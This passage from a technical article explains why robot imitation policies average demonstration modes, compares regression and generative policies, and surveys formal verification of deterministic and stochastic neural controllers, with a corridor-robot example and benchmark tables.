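½(x + 0.5)² + ½(x − 0.5)² = x² + 0.25

The error is smallest at x = 0, which takes the robot straight into the person. Passing on the left, as half the demonstrators did, has an error of 0.5, twice the error at x = 0.

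The path the robot learns depends on the error measure used in training. If 60% of the demonstrators went left, least squares still gives an offset of only 0.1 metres to the left, and the robot hits the person. The average absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.5 metres to the left, so a policy trained on it follows the majority. If the demonstrators split evenly, however, the average absolute error is the same everywhere between the two paths, so training does not steer the policy away from the middle.

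Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, observed this failure on a surgical robot that had learned two ways of grasping tissue. The regression policy never succeeded because training led it to average the two. Another policy, designed to represent several modes by decoding a random hidden code into actions, collapsed to a single mode during training but still succeeded 85% of the time. The robot therefore didn't need both grasps, and a deterministic policy that commits to one of them should also be able to do the task.

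Datres and colleagues also built four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes, and the regression policy failed on all of them. This was a severe test, because each policy had to choose all 60 steps from a single image taken at the start. A robot that keeps replanning might drift slightly to one side, where the demonstrations agree more, but that isn't always enough. In *MARS Policy*, Jia, An and colleagues (2026) used a similar task with four routes to train a deterministic policy that predicts short sequences of actions. It sometimes followed one route to the target, but it frequently got stuck near an obstacle.

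A generative policy can avoid the average because it starts from random noise and transforms it into an action. Some noise values lead to the left path and others to the right. But the transformation is usually continuous, so some values between the two groups must lead to an action in between. Datres and colleagues call these values a bridge. They prove that the number of modes to which the policy gives more than a probability τ is at most

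1 + c(τ) · L / Δ

where Δ is the smallest distance between modes, c(τ) is a constant that depends on τ, and L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the transformation can stretch a difference in the noise. A steep transformation can have narrow bridges. A smoother one has to drop modes or produce more actions that belong to none of them.

In the simulated tasks, the generative policies with steep transitions between modes had negligible bridges and succeeded in 99% to 100% of runs. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the transitions were smoother, roughly half of the interpolated noise values between modes gave invalid paths, and success fell to 47% and 41%. The policies covered nearly all the routes in both cases, so good coverage does not prevent a generative policy from often producing invalid paths. Even a narrow bridge is unacceptable under a hard constraint, which is one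 reason to put such a policy behind a verified filter.

The corridor robot can cross the gap safely if its policy controls speed as well as steering, because it can slow to a stop as the steering swings from left to right. A policy trained only to imitate people will probably learn to do this only if the demonstrators did it.

### Do generative policies succeed because they represent several modes?

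Cheng Chi and co-authors introduced Diffusion Policy, one of the best-known generative policies, in 2023. According to *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025), the hope of capturing multimodal demonstrations motivated this early work, and the literature later credited that ability for the success of generative policies over regression. Pan and colleagues dispute this explanation, arguing that earlier comparisons were confounded because the generative policies also had better network architectures.

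*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) had already compared regression and diffusion in a carefully controlled way. Its two OpenVLA-OFT versions started from the same pretrained model, received the same inputs and produced eight actions at a time. The part of the network that outputs the action also had the same basic design in both. The diffusion version trained for longer because it converged more slowly. Their scores were almost equal. Each is an average over 2,000 simulated episodes, with a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the difference of 0.1 points is well within the noise.

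The regression version took 0.07 seconds to produce a sequence of actions, while diffusion took 1.9 seconds with its full 50 denoising steps and 0.41 seconds with ten. Cutting the steps to ten barely lowered the success rate on the long tasks, but with one step the policy failed every time. At the driving and walking speeds used earlier, the gap between the corridor robot and the person closes by about 1 metre in 0.41 seconds and by less than 0.2 metres in 0.07 seconds.

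This comparison doesn't show that regression can handle multimodal data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstrations used a consistent strategy for each task, and that regression may struggle where several actions are valid. They trained on absolute error, which tends to make a policy follow the majority of demonstrations, as in the corridor example. Their regression policy also beat several generative policies on a real two-armed robot, but those had different architectures and pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about regression itself.

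Pan and colleagues ran a much broader test on 28 benchmarks. They turned each generative network into a regression policy by setting its noise and time inputs to zero, so both kinds of policy had the same architecture. They used three architectures for the single tasks and a pretrained vision-language-action model for the multi-task benchmark. Generative and regression policies performed about equally on most tasks. Generative policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, all of which required high precision, such as inserting a tool. Several tasks that researchers had regarded as multimodal showed no substantial gap.

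To look for modes directly, the same team drew many actions from a trained generative policy in deliberately ambiguous situations, such as a T-shaped block that the robot could push from either side. The actions formed a single cluster each time. The team also replaced the random draw with zero noise, or with the average of 64 sampled actions. Averaging should have ruined the policy's performance if it had learned distinct modes.

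| Task | Zero noise | Random noise | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen tasks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hanging a tool | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Another experiment by Pan and colleagues is less conclusive. They collected new demonstrations from a deterministic policy, so that the data could contain no random choice between modes, and retrained both kinds of policy on them. The generative policy had scored 78% against the other policy's 58% when trained on the original human demonstrations. With the new ones it scored 72% against 64%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. Pan and colleagues rightly conclude that multimodality can't explain the whole advantage, but it could still explain a good part of it on this data. The new demonstrations may also have been easier to imitate for other reasons.

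They suggest instead that generative policies benefit from refining an action in several steps and from noise during training. To test this, they built a two-step deterministic policy. The network first predicts an action, then receives a scaled copy of that prediction and corrects it. During training, the second step starts from the demonstrated action with noise added, but no noise is used when the robot runs. This policy roughly matched the generative ones. On the hardest group of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, it succeeded in 82.2% of runs, compared with 81.6% for the generative policy and 78.0% for least-squares regression. Noise alone gave no improvement over regression, and refinement without noise was worse. As with the constrained learners in the previous section, the randomness was useful in training, and the engineer could remove it before deployment.

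Pan and colleagues find that the successful policies stay closer to what an expert would do when the robot reaches unfamiliar states, but they can't explain why. They also tested only imitation on existing benchmarks and leave open whether the result holds for large-scale pretraining.

Datres and colleagues provide independent evidence that these benchmarks contain little multimodality. They grouped similar observations, counted the distinct sequences of actions that followed, and estimated 1.005 to 1.231 modes per situation on five common simulation benchmarks. LIBERO, which Kim and colleagues used, had at most 1.027. The same method found about 2.3 modes in the tissue-grasping data over a long enough horizon. The two groups' results are therefore more consistent than they first appear. Regression can match generative policies when the demonstrations mostly agree, but it can fail completely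 when they don't.

High-dimensional observations help explain the agreement. Two camera images are almost never identical, so a dataset rarely contains two conflicting actions for the same input, and a deterministic policy can learn to go left from one image and right from a slightly different one. Over 1,000 runs of the kitchen task, Pan and colleagues found that deterministic policies completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as generative ones. The variety came from small differences in the starting situation, much as the starting position replaced the coin in the risk-budget example.

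Such a policy can react sharply to small changes in its input. On the block-pushing task with state inputs, the regression policy was about twice as sensitive as the generative one, but the difference on the kitchen task was small. Near a switching point, a slight sensor error could make the corridor robot pass the person on the other side or waver between the two sides.

When the demonstrations contain several modes, an engineer can still make a generative policy deterministic by fixing the noise instead of drawing it anew each time. If the chosen value leads clearly to one mode, the robot avoids averaging them. Zero is a risky choice because in a perfectly symmetric case it lies midway between the values that lead left and those that lead right. The good results for zero noise in the table come from tasks with no distinct modes, so they don't show whether it works when there are several.

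Jia and colleagues use noise only where the robot has a real decision to make. A small network gives each component of the action a weight between 0 and 1. At 0, the policy starts from the robot's recent actions, and at 1 it starts from pure noise. On four real manipulation tasks with two valid strategies each, this policy kept both strategies. It needed about 5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 28 for an ordinary generative policy and 3 for a deterministic one. It also had the highest success rate, although on at least two of the tasks each policy had only ten trials.

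Even then, the robot picks its strategy at random. *MOSS* (2026) proposes shaping the starting noise so that each region corresponds to a recognisable mode. An engineer or a planner could then decide which mode the robot carries out. This would keep both sides available to the corridor robot and let it choose the one with more room.

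## What can be proved about a deterministic neural policy, and at what cost?

Once an engineer has removed or fixed the randomness, the policy is an ordinary function, and software called a verifier can try to prove things about it. For small networks, proving that the policy never gives an unsafe command for a chosen set of inputs often takes seconds. A proof that covers a whole passage is harder and usually takes far more computing time.

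### Checking a single decision

A single-step check needs a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The verifier has to decide whether any x in X gives an output f(x) in Y.

Suppose a tiny network sets the corridor robot's speed, in metres per second, from the free distance x ahead of it, in metres:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, and many neural networks consist mainly of such units and weighted sums. Here the speed in metres per second equals the distance in metres up to 1 metre, and stays at 1 beyond that. Let X be all distances from 0 to 2 metres, and let Y be all speeds above 1.2 metres per second. The range of f on X is [0, 1], so no output falls in Y and the network is safe. However, the verifier needs a method that also works for networks too large to inspect by hand.

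*Interval bounds* require the least computation of any method. On [0, 2], ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [−1, 2]. This range is sound because it contains every speed the network can produce, but it overlaps Y, so it proves nothing. It includes 2 only because the method combines the highest value of ReLU(x), at x = 2, with the lowest value of ReLU(x − 1), at x ≤ 1, although no single distance gives both.

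Splitting the input region tightens the bounds. On [0, 1] the interval method gives [0, 1], which is exact. On [1, 2] it still gives [0, 2], but on a piece of width w within that region it gives [1 − w, 1 + w], so five pieces of width 0.2 are enough for the proof. One input therefore needs six pieces in total. A network with ten inputs, each cut into six, would need 6^10, or about 60 million, pieces.

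*Linear bounds* track how each unit depends on x. Since x is never negative here, ReLU(x) is x. The second unit may be on or off, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines: ReLU(x − 1) is at least x − 1 and at most x/2. Then f(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1 and at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. This gives the range [0, 1] without any splitting. The choice of line matters, because 0 is also a valid lower line for the second unit but only shows that f(x) is at most 2. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of such lines by gradient steps to tighten the bounds. In larger networks, the bounds nearly always remain somewhat loose.

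*Exact solvers* treat each ReLU as a switch that either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once all the switches are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming finds its highest output. The example has four settings. One is impossible, one occurs only at x = 0, and the other two give f(x) = x on [0, 1] and f(x) = 1 on [1, 2]. A network with 100 ReLUs has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 10³⁰. Solvers rule out most of them in large groups, but the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

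Most current tools combine these ideas in *branch-and-bound*. The verifier computes linear bounds for the whole region. If they are too loose to prove safety, it splits the problem, either by dividing the region or by treating one undecided ReLU as on in one part and off in the other, and bounds each part separately. It stops when it has proved every part safe or found an input that gives an unsafe output. The parts are independent, so a graphics processor can work on many at once.

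No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, because the verification problem is NP-hard, a result that Marzari and colleagues credit to Guy Katz and co-authors in 2017. It is NP-hard because a ReLU network can evaluate a logical formula. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − a computes "not a" and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) computes "a or b". Inputs between 0 and 1 would break this, but an extra output for each input x can detect them by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Checking whether any input makes the formula true while keeping those extra outputs at zero is a verification problem, and it is equivalent to satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

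Researchers have long tested verifiers on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose advisories can be encoded in small neural networks. Many tools now perform about equally on the ACAS Xu property in Marzari and colleagues' comparison. On the other reinforcement-learning tasks in that comparison, tools based on bounds outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

An engineer who wants to fix a policy also needs to know where it fails, and finding all the unsafe inputs is even harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues report times for small, fully connected ReLU networks and single-step properties. On a vertical collision-avoidance task, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, an approximate method, took 12.8 seconds and found 90.8% of the unsafe region. Two sampling-based methods found about the same share in under a second, with errors of 0.02% and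 0.06%.

The approximation was about 500 times faster, but an engineer can't treat everything outside its 90.8% as safe. The approximation is useful for finding faults and collecting training data, but a safety proof requires one that contains every unsafe input, even if it also includes some safe ones.

### From one decision to a whole passage

A single-step check can pass a robot that is already moving too fast to stop in time. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, call the set of states from which failure is unavoidable the losing set. If engineers knew this set, they could add it to the unsafe states and check one step at a time. But computing it exactly can be intractable, and for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can compute it exactly in every case.

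Reachability analysis instead follows all possible runs forward together. The verifier starts with a set containing every permitted starting state and bounds the commands the policy can give in those states. It then applies the motion model to obtain a set containing every possible next state, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the number of steps checked. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to compute these sets with a standard network verifier by treating the policy and the motion model as one large network.

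The sets can grow even when the real robot is settling down. Suppose the corridor robot starts within 0.2 metres of the centre line, and at each step its policy steers back by half of its current offset x:

x_{t+1} = x_t − u_t, where u_t = 0.5 · x_t

The robot's true offset from the centre line halves at each step. A verifier that stores only intervals records that the offset x lies in [−0.2, 0.2] and the control input u in [−0.1, 0.1], but not that they always have the same sign. It therefore computes [−0.3, 0.3] for the next offset, and each further step multiplies the interval's width by 1.5. After four steps the interval extends past a wall 1 metre from the centre line, while the robot is within 1.25 centimetres of the line.

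A verifier that substitutes 0.5x for u gets the right answer, x_{t+1} = 0.5 · x_t. It can stop after one step because the new set of states, [−0.1, 0.1], lies inside the old set, [−0.2, 0.2]. No later state can leave the old set, so the proof holds for all time. With a real network and nonlinear dynamics, the substitution is only approximate, and tracking more dependencies takes more memory and time. Splitting the starting set also helps, but in this example the number of pieces needed for a given precision grows by 50% with every step.

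### What closed-loop proofs cost

The best comparison of tools is an annual competition with shared hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 12 simulated benchmarks. The table shows selected results and lists hidden neurons as layers times neurons per layer.

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Simulated time | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
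|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle-like car | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

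These times are short enough to complete a proof before deployment, but the problems are small. No network in the competition had more than a thousand neurons. The quadrotor proof covers 5 seconds of flight and shows that the aircraft reaches a target altitude, with no obstacles.

The number of state variables and neurons doesn't predict verification time very well. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes and took about 100 times as long as CORA, which represents sets in a way that preserves more of the dependencies between variables. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions. Docking has only four state variables, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and no tool has proved that the controller obeys it. Simulations of that controller look stable, so the lack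 of a proof may well be due more to the tools than to the controller.

How a policy is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. The two navigation policies have the same architecture and task, but one was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single points, and CORA verified that one about 180 times faster. Engineers who intend to verify a policy should therefore probably plan for verification during training, although this comparison covers only one pair of networks. A double-pendulum controller labelled "more robust" violated its specification, but that specification was stricter than the one for its less robust counterpart.

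The competition also includes a closed-loop relative of ACAS Xu called VerticalCAS, in which nine small networks advise a pilot once a second. The pilot's aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten steps. When the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer, only the slowest descent was safe. Each check took less than half a second. The proofs do not cover a pilot who varies the choice from one second to the next.

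Akinwande and colleagues apply branch-and-bound to the whole loop, splitting the robot's possible states at intermediate times as well as at the start. They used versions of the competition's benchmarks that advance in discrete steps, so their times aren't comparable with those in the table. On the unicycle task, their tool CLIPPER took 79 seconds, CORA took 13, and two earlier tools based on exact solvers took 3,941 and 16,348. CLIPPER certified six of the eight tasks whose specifications hold but failed on the quadrotor and docking tasks, as did every other tool in that comparison.

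*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit of this kind of reachability analysis at hundreds of neurons and describes direct proofs as intractable for planners with millions of neurons. A larger network can still be verifiable one step at a time, because the analysis then doesn't have to pass bounds through the motion model and the policy repeatedly.

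Closed-loop proofs can reveal problems that tests miss, but they can also raise false alarms. Kresse and colleagues ran a simulated car 1,000 times without a failure, which supports a failure rate below about 0.3% by the earlier 3/n rule. Reachability analysis still found a possible violation after three steps, which may have been a rare real failure or an overestimate in the analysis. Their method, ReachECO, took 42 seconds to change the policy in 39 small regions and certify the result.

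### Certificates that avoid unrolling time

A barrier certificate replaces the long sequence of sets with a condition on a single moment. It is a function B of the state that meets three requirements:

- B is at most 0 at every permitted starting state.
- B is above 0 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B equals 0, the policy's command keeps it from rising.

A run that starts at or below 0 can then never get above 0, so it can never reach an unsafe state.

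For the corridor robot, let d be the distance to a stationary person and v the robot's speed. The robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so its stopping distance is v²/2. A suitable function is

B(d, v) = v²/2 − d

which is positive when the robot needs more room than it has. As the robot brakes, v²/2 falls at the rate v and d also falls at the rate v, so B stays constant. Any policy that brakes fully wherever B = 0 is therefore safe, whatever it does where B is negative. The simpler function −d fails the third requirement, because a moving robot at d = 0 can't stop instantly. A robot that updates its commands only ten times a second would also need a margin for the delay.

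A Lyapunov function proves that the robot settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. In the steering example, V(x) = x² works because halving the offset cuts V to a quarter. It also proves safety, since a robot that starts where V is at most 0.04 always stays within 0.2 metres of the centre line.

Engineers can rarely write a suitable certificate function for a neural policy by hand, so they often train a second network to act as one. Training only makes the requirements hold at the sampled states, so a verifier then has to check them across the whole region. Any counterexample it finds can be added to the training data. The check is again a single-step problem, but the verifier has to analyze a function that combines the policy, the motion model and the certificate.

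The check must also cover states the robot would never visit, and the number of pieces to check can grow quickly with the number of state variables. Even if no certificate is found, the policy may still be safe.

Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO to verify and repair five cruise-control policies with different amounts of information about the losing set. With no information, ReachECO took 163 seconds on average and searched several steps ahead. With the exact losing set, which for this simple system follows from the braking distance, it took 3 seconds and searched only one step ahead.

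### Turning the network into a decision tree

Another option is to replace the network with something easier to analyse. VIPER, a method that Osbert Bastani and co-authors introduced in 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy. The tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether the distance is below 1.2 metres, and ends in a fixed action. To train it, VIPER runs the current tree, labels each state it reaches with the action the network would take, adds these examples to the training data and fits a new tree. A tree trained only on the network's own runs would perform badly, because its small mistakes would lead it into states that those runs never visited. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have worse consequences.

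Each leaf of the tree assigns one action to a box of states, so the verifier has to bound the robot's motion but not a neural network's output.

The engineer has to deploy the tree itself to benefit from the proof, and this usually sacrifices some precision. The rule "brake when d is at most v²/2" has a curved boundary, but a tree that compares one variable at a time with fixed thresholds can only approximate it with a staircase. If each step covers half a metre per second, the tree must treat every speed between 1.5 and 2 metres per second as 2, and so brakes 2 metres from the person. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second needs only 1.125 metres, so it brakes 0.875 metres too early. Halving the width of the steps reduces this error to about 0.41 metres but doubles the number of steps. With several variables the tree can become very large, and thresholds on individual pixels are a poor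 way to recognise a person in a camera image.

Kresse and colleagues avoid the translation by training a policy that already has this structure. The policy consists mainly of small lookup tables. It rounds its inputs, which divides the states into a finite number of cells with one action each. They therefore verify the deployed policy itself. They report that earlier work found such policies comparable to ordinary neural networks on demanding simulated control tasks, but their own proofs cover only systems with few state variables.

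### What the proof leaves out

A correct proof can still be useless if it relies on the wrong equations of motion. One competition benchmark requires a controller to keep a pendulum within a given range of angles, and whether it succeeds depends on seemingly minor differences in how timing is modelled. Three tools proved that the controller succeeds when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds that command between updates. A fourth tool, immrax, modelled the network as reacting continuously, and under that assumption the controller fails. It also fails in the version that Akinwande and colleagues used, which advances the pendulum in discrete steps.

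An engineer can allow for model error by adding a bounded disturbance and proving safety for every value within the bounds. This makes the reachable sets grow faster. Most of the competition's motion models include no disturbance, and the unicycle model allows an acceleration error of only 0.0001. A delivery robot with worn tyres or an uneven load would need a much larger allowance. The times in the table give little indication of how long that proof would take.

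*Perception.* The networks in the competition receive the state as exact numbers, but the corridor robot has to estimate a person's position from a camera and a laser scanner. A verifier can allow for an error of, say, 10 centimetres in that estimate, but the proof then doesn't apply if the error is larger or the camera misses the person altogether. Verifying the vision network as well would require a mathematical description of every image in which a person might appear, and small changes to the pixels of a few photographs cover very few of those images.

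A recurrent policy carries an internal state from one step to the next, which the corridor robot might use to remember that someone has just gone through a doorway. The verifier has to work out which states the policy could actually reach. Marzari and colleagues explain that the usual approximations include impossible states, so the verifier may report a failure that could never happen. Checking only the states seen in tests could instead miss a real failure.

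Many recent robot policies use transformers, which compare all parts of their input with one another. This comparison multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes the results through a smooth function, so verifiers cannot treat it as on or off, as they do ReLUs. Some tools can bound a transformer's outputs for a single step, but Marzari and colleagues regard faithful verification over histories of varying length as an open problem.

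After retraining a policy, the engineer has to run the whole proof again, and the new policy may have failures that the old one didn't. Kresse and colleagues tried to repair ordinary neural policies for their cruise-control problem by training them for another 200,000 steps with a method called STLGym. Some of the policies became much worse at the task, and none was safe in every test run.

Repairing only the faulty regions of a policy leaves most of it unchanged. With the losing set known, ReachECO certified all five lookup-table policies in about 2 seconds each and changed roughly 8% of their cells. A loop of verification and retraining also succeeded on the same kind of policy, but it took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the cells. For ordinary ReLU networks, a similar loop took about 1,760 seconds on average, or roughly half an hour. That is acceptable for a policy that changes once a year,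 but it would be a burden if the engineer wants to update the policy after every shift.

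## Can a stochastic policy itself be verified?

Engineers can verify a stochastic policy directly, but the proof usually puts an upper bound on the probability of failure and doesn't rule failure out. The reason is easiest to see in a policy that chooses from a short list of actions, such as "brake" and "drive on". The network gives each action a a score z_a, known as a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

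π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

A softmax policy makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. An exponential is never zero, so in every state the robot has some chance of taking every action. If driving on would injure the person ahead, a hard constraint requires the probability of "drive on" to be zero, and no finite score can make it zero.

To find out how likely a failure is, an engineer can analyse groups of similar states, model every state separately, look for a certificate function, or count failures in test runs.

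### Bounding the policy over groups of states

Bacci and Parker analyse groups of states. They assume that the environment responds to each action in a known, deterministic way, so all the chance lies in the policy. For a single starting state, the probability of failing within k steps then follows from a short recursion:

F_k(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · F_{k−1}(E(s, a))

Here E(s, a) is the state that follows action a. F equals 1 in every failure state, and F_0 equals 0 everywhere else. The method groups starting states into polyhedra (regions with flat sides) to cover them all at once. For the corridor robot, one polyhedron might contain every state with a distance from 1 to 1.5 metres and a speed from 0.6 to 0.8 metres per second.

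For each polyhedron, a mixed-integer program finds the lowest and highest logit of every action, treating each ReLU as a switch, as the exact solvers in the previous section do. Combining the lowest logit for braking with the highest logits for the other actions gives the lowest possible probability of braking, and the opposite combination gives the highest.

If the two probabilities for some action differ by more than a chosen threshold, the method splits the polyhedron. Solving the programs is slow, so the method first samples 1,000 states from the polyhedron. If their probabilities differ too much, it splits the polyhedron immediately. Otherwise, it computes the exact range. To place the cut, it tries each direction in which the polyhedron has a side and looks for the position that best separates states where the action is likely from states where it is unlikely.

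For each piece and each action, the method then computes a polyhedron that contains every state the robot could reach in one step, and it repeats this until it has covered k steps. The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models, solves it backwards from the last step. At every step, the calculation assumes that the robot is in the worst piece of its current polyhedron and that the probabilities take their worst values within the ranges, so the true failure probability can't exceed the calculated one.

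Bacci and Parker's earlier method, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needed no probability ranges. Its policies were deterministic, and the randomness came from the actuators, which might ignore a command or carry it out twice. The probability of such a fault depends only on the command, so it is the same in every state where the policy gives that command. A stochastic policy's action probabilities can vary by state, so it might brake with probability 0.99 in one state and 0.6 in the next.

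### How a bound becomes loose

Suppose a person stands in front of the corridor robot for seven steps, and the robot fails if it drives on at any of them. The policy brakes with probability 0.97 at each step, so the true failure probability is 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19%.

Across one polyhedron, the logit for braking ranges from 1.60 to 2.88 and the logit for driving on ranges from −1.88 to −0.60. The two always differ by 3.48, so the probability of braking stays at 0.97. But the method bounds each logit separately, so it combines the lowest logit for braking, 1.60, with the highest logit for driving on, −0.60, although no state has both. With a difference of only 2.2, it can prove only that the robot brakes with probability at least 0.90. Over seven steps, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 1 − 0.90⁷, or 52%.

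Halving the polyhedron can halve both ranges. The provable braking probability then rises to 0.945, and the failure bound falls to 33%. With four pieces, the bound is 25%. Further splitting can bring it arbitrarily close to 19%, but each piece adds its own optimisation problems and successors at the next step.

The range in this example runs from 0.90 to 0.99, a difference of 0.09. Bacci and Parker's strictest threshold was 0.1, which would not trigger a split here. A threshold that looks tight for one step can therefore leave a large error after seven. Wide ranges do no harm in states where either action is safe, so their effect on the final bound depends on which states have them.

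### Seven steps in two and a half hours

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three simulated tasks, using a four-core PC and a limit of three hours per proof. The policies had two hidden layers, with 32 units per layer for a bouncing ball and 64 per layer for cruise control and an inverted pendulum. The table shows some of their results.

| Task | Steps | Shape of the groups | Splitting threshold | Reuse of earlier groups | Failure bound | Minutes |
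|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | Yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | No | 0.12 | 52 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 0.057 | 69 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |

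A rectangle limits each variable separately. An octagon can also limit the sum or difference of two variables, so it can represent a fact such as "the faster cars are further away". "Reuse" means that when a new group lies inside one the program has already analysed, the program uses the larger group instead. This saves time but usually loosens the bound.

The four cruise-control results are for the same task, but their bounds on the probability of failure vary by a factor of 20. An engineer who saw only the bound of 0.62 might reject a policy that fails in at most 3.1% of runs. On the pendulum, reusing groups did not change the bound, but the analysis timed out with smaller thresholds and with other shapes.

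A bound on the failure probability can be far from the true value. For the bouncing ball, the analysis with rectangles gave an upper bound of 0.63, but using octagons instead showed that the probability is zero. We may learn little about the policy from this result, though. The agent has to hit the ball at the right moments to keep it bouncing, and a softmax policy sometimes takes the wrong action. Its failure probability can therefore be exactly zero only if no sequence of actions makes the ball stop within 20 steps. Either Bacci and Parker rounded a tiny probability to zero, or any policy would have had a failure probability of zero.

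The time limit causes a similar problem in the cruise control analysis. The controlled car follows a leader that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and it can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared. It may start 3 metres behind the leader and 4 metres per second faster. Even at full braking, it would gain 8 metres on the leader before matching its speed, so it will eventually crash under any policy. The bound of 0.031 is possible only because the analysis ends after seven steps.

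At ten commands per second, the corridor robot completes seven steps in 0.7 seconds and needs 200 steps for a whole passage. Bacci and Parker generally report the longest horizon they could check within three hours. Their method also requires a finite list of actions, so it does not apply to a diffusion policy or to a policy that adds Gaussian noise to a steering angle.

### Model checking every state

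If the robot's world has a finite number of states, an engineer can calculate the failure probability without grouping states together. Fixing the policy produces a Markov chain, and model checking computes the probability that this chain ever reaches a given state.

For example, suppose the corridor robot is close to a person. It brakes with probability 0.97 and otherwise drives on and hits the person. After each braking step the person walks away with probability one half, and if they stay, the robot faces the same choice again. The probability x of an eventual collision satisfies

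x = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5 × x

which gives x = 0.058. A model checker solves a system with one such equation for every state. The calculation covers chance in the policy and in the person's behaviour, and it needs no time limit.

Gross and Spieker build the chain from the initial state. They query the policy for its action probabilities there, add every state that an action with positive probability could lead to, and repeat this for each new state. A program called Storm then checks the finished chain. The size of the policy's network hardly matters because they only query it and never analyse its weights. One of their policies had two layers of 1,024 neurons, 16 times as wide as Bacci and Parker's largest.

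The cost depends instead on the number of states that the policy can reach. A stochastic policy reaches more of them than a simplified version that always takes the most probable action:

| Task | States, simplified | Time | States, stochastic | Time | Probability, simplified and stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a busy road safely | 123 | 2.5 s | 496 | 11 s | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| Climber hit by a falling object | 8,192 | 146 s | 40,960 | 1,313 s | 0 and 1 |
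| Collision with a moving obstacle in under 100 steps | 625 | 1.5 s | 15,625 | 1,325 s | 0.84 and 0.84 |

On the obstacle task, checking the stochastic policy took nearly 900 times as long as checking the simplified version, and the results matched to two decimal places. The simplified version was just as accurate on the road-crossing task, but not on the climbing task, the computer game mentioned earlier. An engineer can't tell whether the simplified version is accurate for a given task without checking the stochastic policy too.

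A real robot has continuous states. Dividing each of four variables into 100 intervals would produce 100 million cells, each treated as one state. At the speed at which the climbing task's model was built, building this one would take about 37 days, if it fitted in memory. The result would apply only to the rounded model. To extend it to the robot, the engineer would have to bound how much the policy and the motion vary within each cell. Those bounds would give ranges of probabilities, as in Bacci and Parker's method.

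### Certificates that fall on average

The barrier certificates in the previous section never rise above zero during a run. With randomness, a certificate can rise on an unlucky step even if the robot is generally becoming safer. A certificate can instead be based on a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Such a certificate only has to fall on average.

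Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, consider a robot that must reach a target without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. They look for a continuous function V of the state that meets four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every permitted starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
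- At every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

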